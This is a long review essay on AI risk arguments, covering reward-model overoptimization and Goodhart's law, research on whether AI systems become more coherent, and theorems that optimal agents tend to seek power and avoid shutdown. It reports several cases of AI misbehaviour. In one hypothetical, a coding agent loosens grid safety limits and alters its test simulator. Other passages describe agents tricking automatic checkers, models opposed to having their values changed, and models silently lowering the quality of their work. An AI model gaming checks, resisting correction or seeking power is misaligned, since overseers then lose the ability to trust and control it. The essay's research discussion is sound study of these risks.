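Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

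√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons that people have made and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. The square root of ln M accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak for their smallest proxy, though plain ln M did nearly as well, at 99.0 percent. More data therefore moves the peak, but very slowly. If the square-root rule holds, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about a trillion.

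Their theory also suggests that a decline in the true score can be avoided. If a proxy gives each answer its expected true score based on the evidence, an answer unlike anything in the data gets only an average score. Optimizing that proxy harder makes the true score level off instead of falling. In practice, the decline comes from reward models that give very high scores to answers unlike their training data.

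### Rare but enormous errors

Whether the true value keeps rising, levels off or falls can depend on how often the proxy's error is enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. An extremely high U must come from a high V, a high X or both.

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both are light-tailed, which means extreme values of either are very rare. A score of 20 is therefore much more likely to come from a true value of 10 and an error of 10 than from a true value of 0 and an error of 20, so selecting for a high score also selects for a high true value.

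Now suppose instead that the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. An error near 20 is only about 16 times rarer than one near 10, whereas a true value of 10 is still almost impossible. An extremely high score is then nearly always the result of one huge error. This is a heavy-tailed error. The table gives the average true value among options whose proxy score is above a threshold:

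| Proxy score above | True value, light-tailed error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, moderate selection raises the true value, but extreme selection returns it to its average of zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the error is independent and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's. If an independent error has a light enough tail, the true value can grow without limit.

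A high correlation between the proxy and the goal is not enough to tell which case applies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.99. If the errors have heavy tails, selecting more strictly than the top 14 percent may be counterproductive. If the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the measure remains informative until selection reaches roughly the top one in 50 billion, and the goal keeps improving even beyond that.

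Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. When one of them scored 16,000 passages written by a chatbot, the scores roughly followed a normal distribution. The same model's scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret, but a search for passages with extreme scores found no enormous ones. This is fairly good evidence that the errors had light tails too. But light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurred because the errors were not independent, since the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also make an answer worse.

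Light tails offer much less protection when errors depend on an answer's true value. Suppose a grader makes errors only on mediocre answers, those with a true value between −1 and 1, and these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. An answer can score above 10 by being ten standard deviations better than average, or by being mediocre and getting an error of about five standard deviations. The second is far more common, so as the threshold rises, nearly all the answers that score above it have a true value of at most 1.

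The goal can even fall faster when the error has a lighter tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the proxy threshold m rises, the average value of the goal falls toward its minimum of zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a higher b means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, this factor is 1/100 when b is 3 and 1/10,000 when b is 5.

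### From useless to disastrous

In the heavy-tailed case, "catastrophic Goodhart" only returns the true value to its level before optimization. A chatbot's answers, for example, would be no better than the starting model's. The argument about slightly wrong goals reaches a much worse conclusion because it compares the result with a random arrangement of matter, which would kill everyone. The harm that extreme optimization can do therefore depends heavily on the range of outcomes a system can bring about.

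The effect of optimizing a proxy harder also depends on where its errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that harm can grow without limit if the largest errors occur at the worst outcomes, even when the errors average zero and have the same small variance at every level of the goal. They also simulated a content recommender, using a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was but had a 0.8 correlation with the goal. Out of 100,000 versions, the one that scored highest on the measure achieved 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

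In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show when optimizing a proxy harder would lead to catastrophe. They compare acting at random with competently pursuing a random goal. A humanoid robot that moves at random will probably fall over and do no further harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two outcomes, so the danger comes from the robot's competence at pursuing its goal.

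Marklund and colleagues prove that a perfectly informed maximizer of a fixed goal about outcomes will fall below a safety threshold unless its designers supply at least D/p bits of information about what they want. p measures how likely a capable agent would be to bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If the threshold is 0.5, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and maximizing an unrelated goal would yield about 0.01, then D is 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the designers need at least 2.3 million bits, about the size of a small photo file. They expect the real requirement to be more like millions or billions of terabytes, which nobody could supply. Their conclusion therefore depends on quantities that are very hard to estimate.

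The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives designers no information about any other. A second version lets designers generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much, but people generalize more widely than that. If someone objects to one blackout, designers don't need to ask about each of the others.

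A further result, called Goldilocks' Law, is that limited optimization can be beneficial. However little information the designers supply, some proxy does better than the harmless starting point if it is optimized weakly enough. Together, the theorems support the danger premise for one class of goals, but they do not show how far optimization can go before the benefits give way to catastrophe. The continuity premise requires that point to come well before optimization is perfect.

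### Stopping early

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot find in advance the point where further optimization becomes harmful. Training never satisfies its stated objective exactly, and the objective never captures everything the developers intend. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can know how the errors are distributed. Maier and colleagues consider it plausible that continued optimization becomes harmful by default, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the size of the model.

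Arguments from idealized maximizers give good support for the claim that there will always be some gap between the proxy and the goal. Their claim about what happens by default is weaker, because it assumes that thicker-tailed errors make matters worse. That is not always true when the errors depend on the goal, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. Without a rough idea of how much optimization is too much, nobody can tell whether the proposed limit leaves a wide enough margin.

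Developers can already ask people to rate fresh answers as training proceeds, and stop when the ratings no longer improve. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Developers can also replace the proxy as they go. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds βd ln k to the final score. With β = 0.1 and d = 10, ten rounds would add 2.3. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues had not tested.

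Stopping early works well when people can judge the results and the harm is gradual and reversible. If a chatbot's answers get worse, its developers can go back to an earlier version. Marklund and colleagues describe a riskier case, in which a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid. The agent is scored on how few outages occur and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both parts of the score look excellent until a catastrophic blackout occurs.

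Staying close to the starting model is not a complete safeguard either. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model could behave exactly as before 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise do something that the proxy overrates by a million points. Its average score would rise by 1,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the starting model can be arbitrarily small in such cases, so a developer who monitored only the divergence would see almost no change.

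Optimization can also continue after training ends. Best-of-n sampling optimizes for a proxy without changing the model, and an agent that compares thousands of plans before acting does something similar. Limits on training therefore have to be paired with limits on how hard the finished system searches, which is the idea behind designs such as quantilizers. Either limit will sometimes make the system miss a better plan, because it stops short of the plan with the highest proxy score.

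## Whether AI systems become more coherent as they improve

Researchers have begun to use language models to test the convergence premise, that optimization moves AI systems toward the idealized maximizer. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Some report that models become more coherent as they improve, and others that they often become less so. Much of the conflict comes from using one word for three properties:

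- Consistent answers: a system gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again.
- Staying on task: it keeps working toward one objective over a long series of steps.
- Consistent preferences: its choices fit a single ranking of outcomes.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A traveller who is indifferent between two hotels may pick a different one on each visit, even though their preferences are consistent. A stopped clock always shows the same time but has no preferences. A company board may run the company for decades even if a majority of its members prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A.

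### The hot mess theory

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. To test the idea, he recruited a small group of researchers in neuroscience and machine learning. Four people chose 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked them by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

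The people ranking intelligence largely agreed, but those ranking coherence differed widely. This may be partly because the instructions described coherence in several ways, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Sohl-Dickstein also warned that people may find a smart entity's plans hard to follow and mistake them for incoherence.

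Even if the survey is right, less coherent systems could be more effective. Google, for example, is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, but it can do far more. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 90 to 50 percent, effective capability rises from 9 to 50.

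### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. They split a model's error into two parts. A bathroom scale that always shows two kilograms too much has bias, which is a consistent error. A scale that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it has variance. For a model,

Error = Bias² + Variance

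Error-incoherence = total variance over all questions / total error over all questions

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues associate bias, the consistent part of the error, with the classic fear of a machine that steadily pursues the wrong goal. They associate variance, the inconsistent part, with industrial accidents.

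One of their ways of calculating these quantities treats the answer to a multiple-choice question as a list of numbers, with 1 for the option the model picks and 0 for each of the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct list, so a wrong pick has an error of 2. Bias² compares the model's average answer with the correct one, and variance compares each answer with the average. Suppose the correct answer is A and three models each answer 30 times:

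| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A 15 times; B, C and D 5 times each | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 67% |
| A 29 times, B once | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 97% |

The main results for multiple-choice questions use a different formula, based on the KL divergence, but Hägele and colleagues found the same patterns with both formulas.

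Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that reason through a problem in text before answering. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For each of the 500 software repairs, they ran 30 attempts and recorded which automatic tests the repaired code passed.

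### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. When they grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them, the errors were least consistent in the groups with the longest reasoning. In software repair, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the model took. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

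Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate on average, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. Larger reasoning budgets, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

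Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, measuring each question's difficulty by the length of the largest model's reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed similar trends, but the Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

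Part of the trend on easy questions could come from mistakes in the answer keys, which Hägele and colleagues assumed had none. If a key is wrong about a few questions, a perfect model will disagree with it every time, and the calculation will count the disagreement as bias. As a model's real errors disappear, these disagreements make up a larger share of its measured errors, so its errors look more consistent.

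In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to act as optimizers. The objective was to reach the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, were trained to predict the next step of a hand-written program that repeatedly took a small step downhill. Each then took 2,048 steps on its own. The larger transformers did better, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers concluded that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

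That suggests a system might acquire a definite goal well before it became good at maximizing it. But the networks were tiny and the task was very simple. The networks also always output their most probable next digit, so the variance came from differences between 4,096 starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

Inconsistent errors are relatively easy to reduce. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to the same science question in groups of up to 32, a method called ensembling. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. For the second model in the table, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.67 to 0.07 and the total error from 1 to 0.4. Its error-incoherence would fall from 67 to 17 percent. An agent acting in the world can't average emails it has already sent, but it can often compare ten drafts before sending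 one. In such cases, engineers can use more computing power to make the system more consistent, and the remaining mistakes will be those it makes every time.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: how far the model departs from its training objective, and how far that objective departs from what its designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear correct answers. They worry that it will come to dominate when designers specify the objective badly, because the model's other errors will shrink toward zero as it becomes more capable. The result would be a system that consistently pursues a proxy, much as the argument from idealized maximizers predicts.

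### What the ratio leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both bias and variance shrink. For example, if bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, total error falls from 0.8 to 0.3 but error-incoherence rises from 50 to 67 percent. The critique also points out that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. In the table, the model that is always wrong has the lowest error-incoherence, and the one that is right 29 times out of 30 has the highest.

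When a question has only one tempting wrong answer, the version of error-incoherence in the table equals the model's chance of being right, so a system approaching perfection could have an error-incoherence approaching 1. The ratio describes what kind of mistakes a model makes. The fall in total error is better evidence about the convergence premise, and it shows that larger models get closer to ideal performance on these tasks.

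The critique also objects that the paper emphasizes its results selectively, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. In a reply to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the study measured.

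Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not fully control for difficulty either. Suppose a short argument leads to answer A, while B, C and D each need a long one. Nearly all short attempts will then end in A, and long attempts will be spread over several answers, whoever is doing the reasoning. If many questions are like this, the wider spread among long attempts reflects the structure of the questions and doesn't show that thinking longer makes a model less consistent.

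Error-incoherence also combines several kinds of failure. An agent may forget an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look up information it needed, or have all the relevant facts and weigh them badly. Researchers could separate these by repeating the instruction just before the agent decides, then giving it a chance to ask for information, and seeing which failures remain. If most failures are lapses of memory, better memory could make agents much more consistent on long tasks, and the trend that Hägele and colleagues measured might not continue.

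Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Of all systems that move from one state to another, as a language model does while it writes, only a vanishingly small fraction optimize a fixed objective. The critique responds that systems that write grammatical English are also very rare, yet training reliably produces them. Developers do not pick systems at random, and they are working hard to build ones that can carry out long tasks.

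High accuracy on single tries can also hide inconsistency. Suppose two models each answer 97 percent of a test's questions correctly on a single try, and are then scored on how many questions they get right five times in a row. One model always fails the same questions and gets the rest right, so it would still score 97 percent. The other has an independent 97 percent chance of being right on every try, so it would score only about 86 percent.

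### The length of tasks that agents complete

The best evidence that AI systems are getting better at staying on task comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. An agent is often several times faster than the expert, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

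According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the best public models in February and March 2026, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. METR judged that the companies' unreleased models were probably at 16 hours or more. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new measurements included much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

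This is strong evidence about the direction of the trend. A typical task lasting several hours might be to debug a complicated program in which each repair reveals a new problem, so the agent has to remember what it has tried and keep working toward the same result. The growth is compatible with the finding that a model's errors become less consistent the longer it works, because newer models can work through much longer tasks before they fail.

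The models with a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours had an 80 percent horizon of only about 1.5 hours. If an agent had the same chance in every hour of work of making an error that ruins the task, a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80 percent horizon of 3.9 hours. The larger gap suggests that some short tasks are too hard for these agents while some long ones are easy. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore consistent, although a missing skill would explain them as well as a wrong goal would.

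The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them is not shrinking. METR does not have enough tasks to measure a 99 percent horizon. If the curve implied by the 12-hour and 1.5-hour figures held at that level, the 99 percent horizon would be under a minute, and at tenfold growth a year it would take about three years to reach 12 hours. This is only an illustration of how a system can move toward the ideal quickly and still be far from it.

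Measuring long tasks is also difficult. An earlier set of 228 tasks contained 31 that would take a person at least eight hours, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. An agent that tricks an automatic checker has stayed on task only in the sense that it pursued a proxy for the intended task.

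Progress is slower on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, models designed new ways of evaluating AI in METR's November tests, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Developers can most easily reward a model for success when a computer can check its work, so the fastest improvement may be limited to that kind of work.

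Longer horizons make the proximity premise more plausible for tasks that people assign, but they do not show that a system will acquire goals of its own. An agent that runs a company for ten years would have much more reason to gather resources than one that spends 12 hours repairing a program and has no further use for them once it stops.

### Preferences that fit one ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found a clear trend toward coherence in the preferences of language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only the reply "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

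Next, they looked for a utility function that could account for the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard normal distribution is below z. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, property rights have an average of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 percent of the time. The more accurately the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, the better a single ranking describes the model.

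Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU and found that the predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Circular preferences also became rarer. A model that chose by tossing coins would have a circular preference among three outcomes 25 percent of the time, but the largest models had one less than 1 percent of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

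Forced choices cannot show whether a model's preferences are complete, because a model with a preferential gap between two outcomes still has to pick one. Mazeika and colleagues treated confident choices that stayed the same when the question was reworded as a sign of completeness. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then consistently chooses it.

If these trends continued, they would produce a system with consistent preferences, but not necessarily one like a paperclip maximizer. The models' utilities became more alike as capability increased, probably because their training data overlapped. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. They were also more opposed to having their own values changed, which fits instrumental convergence, although Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that current models resist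 such changes. In one alarming case, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

As models grew, their choices about delayed money moved away from one standard of coherence, because a hyperbolic curve better described how they valued it, as it does for people. Suppose an agent divides the value of any sum arriving in t months by 1 + 0.1t. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which is worth only $923 to it. But it prefers $1,200 in fifteen months, worth $480, to $1,000 in twelve months, worth $455. A year later, if it still uses the same curve, it will want to switch to the $1,000. An exponential curve, which reduces the value by the same percentage every month, never leads to such reversals. Mazeika and colleagues emphasize instead that the hyperbolic curve gives more weight to the distant future.

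### One ranking or several

A model's inconsistent choices may not be random errors around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven open-weight models. A single ranking with independent random errors would limit how inconsistent a model's choices could be. For example, if the model picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. They asked the models about every pair in four lists of 50 items and found violations of this rule too large for any such ranking to explain, even when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

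One list came from dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues think such cycles arise much as they do when a board votes by majority, because several consistent rankings each influence the model's choices. Using their method, they found the equivalent of nearly five rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to the car dilemmas, but only one in Gemma 4 31B's. They found about three in Gemma 4 31B's answers about which of two jokes was funnier.

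The largest of these models had only 35 billion parameters, so the study does not refute the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported. Also, a model with very few cycles can still have some that random errors cannot explain. The study leaves open whether more training would merge the rankings into one or make each ranking more precise while the model continues to switch between them. In the second case, the model could start a long plan under one ranking and continue it under another.

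Other researchers disagree about how to interpret inconsistent choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences together with its flaws in acting on them, such as random lapses and a tendency to repeat earlier choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines a practical use of language models, in which a person describes their tastes and the model assigns dollar values to items on that person's behalf. As its title indicates, those values are inconsistent with one another.

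### Whether the preferences act as goals

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not affect what a model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations as entries in a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either highly or near the bottom.

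If the rankings worked as goals, the models should have put more effort into entries written for outcomes they preferred. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake, and those written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since the entries they wrote when urged to try hard won 76.8 percent of the time. These models could reach the maximum on Mazeika and colleagues' measure of coherence without thereby gaining a motive to gather resources or stop people from using an off switch.

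The models did write worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Entries from the models that agreed to take part won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the models may have been acting on a trained aversion rather than weighing outcomes. Still, the result shows that a model can adjust the quality of its work to the consequences without being told to.

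Researchers can also look for goals in agents' actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a common method is to compare an agent's actions with the best possible ones for a given goal. But a wrong turn in a maze might mean either that the agent isn't trying to reach the exit or that it doesn't know the way. The study therefore also changes the agent's surroundings, gives it tasks with several goals, and examines its internal representations.

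Better measurements might not settle whether AI systems become more coherent as they improve if goal-directedness depends partly on the observer, as the title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) suggests. Two researchers could then watch the same agent improve and disagree about whether it was becoming more like a maximizer. They could still agree on how often it finished a task, gave the same answer twice, or tried to stop someone from switching it off.

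## Which risk conclusions survive when agents are imperfect

The AI systems that researchers have measured make inconsistent errors, and some have preferences that don't fit any single ranking. An argument about a perfect maximizer can still apply to these systems if its conclusion doesn't depend on the maximizer being perfect. One way to check is robustness analysis, which means changing the argument's assumptions one at a time and seeing whether the conclusion still follows.

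### Agreement among false models

The biologist Richard Levins recommended this method in 1966. No model of an animal population can include everything that affects the population, so every model makes false simplifications, and any of these could produce a surprising result. Levins suggested studying the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the simplifications in any one model.

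The standard example is a model of predators and prey. In its simplest version, the average number of prey is proportional to the predators' death rate, and the average number of predators is proportional to the rate at which prey multiply. Suppose predators die at 20 percent a year, prey multiply at 50 percent a year, and a farmer sprays a pesticide that kills an extra 10 percent of both each year. The predators' death rate rises to 30 percent and the prey's growth rate falls to 40 percent, so on average there are 50 percent more prey and 20 percent fewer predators. If the prey are pests, spraying makes the problem worse. In 2008 the philosophers Michael Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman found the same effect after limiting the number of prey the land could support, and again in simulations that tracked individual animals.

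Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins's method in 1993. They argued that biologists could trust a result implied by all their models if they knew that one of the models was true, but that if every model is false, the shared result may come from a shared false assumption. The philosopher William Wimsatt had already described such a case. Mathematical models of group selection, in which whole groups of organisms compete, had implied that it would rarely matter, but they shared assumptions that made it weak.

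Levins replied that the models also share a core that biologists have other reasons to believe, such as the fact that predators eat prey. Varying everything else shows whether the result comes from that core. Weisberg defends robustness analysis more modestly, as showing that if a real system has the core, the result will follow unless something interferes. Biologists still have to check by observation whether the system has the core. For AI risk, this means finding out what makes a perfect maximizer resist shutdown, then checking whether real machines have it too.

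### Two thirds of goals

The best-studied conclusion of this kind is that agents with most goals will seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for agents that always act optimally. A simplified Pac-Man game shows how the proof works. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. Suppose each goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A fruit has the highest value in four of the six possible goals, so Pac-Man goes right for two thirds of them.

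The general theorem compares the futures that two actions leave open. If the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after the other, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with only one future, so most shuffles favour avoiding it, at least for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. "Most" refers to the number of shuffles, not to how likely an AI is to have those goals.

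Turner and colleagues define the power of a position s by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent already has. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is how much each step's reward counts relative to the previous step's. If each reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, an agent that can choose between two lasting outcomes has a power of 2/3, and an agent with only one available has a power of 1/2.

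An optimal agent doesn't always seek more power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent can move to a position with a power of 3/4 or one of 2/3, but moving to the more powerful position is optimal for only a third of goals and a detour for the rest. They also stress that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, since real agents rarely act optimally and usually cannot observe everything around them.

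### Letting the agent make mistakes

Suppose Pac-Man chooses a direction at random 20 percent of the time and chooses correctly otherwise. The share of goals for which he goes right becomes an average:

0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.63

The tendency weakens gradually, as the continuity premise requires, and disappears only when every choice is random.

Later mistakes matter too, because an option is worth less to an agent that may not use it well. If Pac-Man knew that he would pick a fruit at random after going right, going right would be worth the average of the two fruits. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, he would then go right for half of all goals. If he expected to pick a fruit at random 20 percent of the time, but made no mistake about which way to turn, he would go right for 63 percent of goals. If he made both kinds of mistake, he would go right for 61 percent.

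Noise has a much larger effect when the agent faces the same irreversible choice repeatedly. Suppose a machine has ten chances to accept permanent shutdown and chooses at random 20 percent of the time. A machine whose goal favours staying on will accept by mistake 10 percent of the time, so it has only a 35 percent chance of getting through all ten. If two thirds of the machines have goals that favour staying on, about 23 percent of all the machines will still be running at the end. This is reassuring only if the choice keeps coming up, and a machine that disabled the switch at its first opportunity would not face the other nine.

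Limited knowledge can even reverse the tendency. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go left, where it can easily reach either of two outcomes, or right, where there are three. Two of the outcomes on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomical number, and every other action there leads to the third. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, an optimal agent goes right for three fifths of goals. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. It knows of two outcomes on the left and one on the right, so it goes left for two thirds of goals.

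### Agents that do not optimize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. Its theorem depends instead on whether changing an agent's settings, such as the values in its utility function, can redirect the agent. If every setting that leads the agent to a small set of outcomes has n shuffled versions that lead it to a larger set, with no version counted twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. In the Pac-Man game, n is 2 because swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives two such versions.

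Many kinds of agent meet this condition, including one that picks better outcomes more often without always picking the best, and one that accepts any outcome that is good enough. Even an agent that always chooses the worst outcome meets it, because the worst outcome is a fruit in four of the six assignments. Averaged over the six assignments, any rule that depends only on the values of the three outcomes selects each outcome a third of the time, and so selects a fruit two thirds of the time.

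An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also goes right two thirds of the time, although it doesn't want anything. If it picked a direction at random instead, it would go right only half the time. The agent has to be able to steer to whichever outcome it picks, and every agent the theorem covers has that ability. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that always goes left, whatever its settings.

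Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods generally let developers redirect agents toward more outcomes. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. An early learning program called DQN could not find its way out of the first room, so no reward could make it pursue anything elsewhere. A program that explored better could take a key in the first room or a sword further on, and swapping the rewards for the two would change which it pursued. If they are right, the convergence premise could hold in a form that does not require machines to become coherent. Turner and Tadepalli also expect, but do not prove, that a method that approaches optimal behaviour will show the same tendencies after some finite amount of computing. That would support the continuity premise. Without an estimate of how much computing that takes, it would not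 support the proximity premise.

Turner and Tadepalli's work is impressive but one-sided as robustness analysis. They vary how the agent chooses, but in every case they count shuffled goals and give each shuffle equal weight. Orzack and Sober's objection applies directly, because agreement among these models can't show that real goals resemble a random shuffle.

### Goals that fit the training

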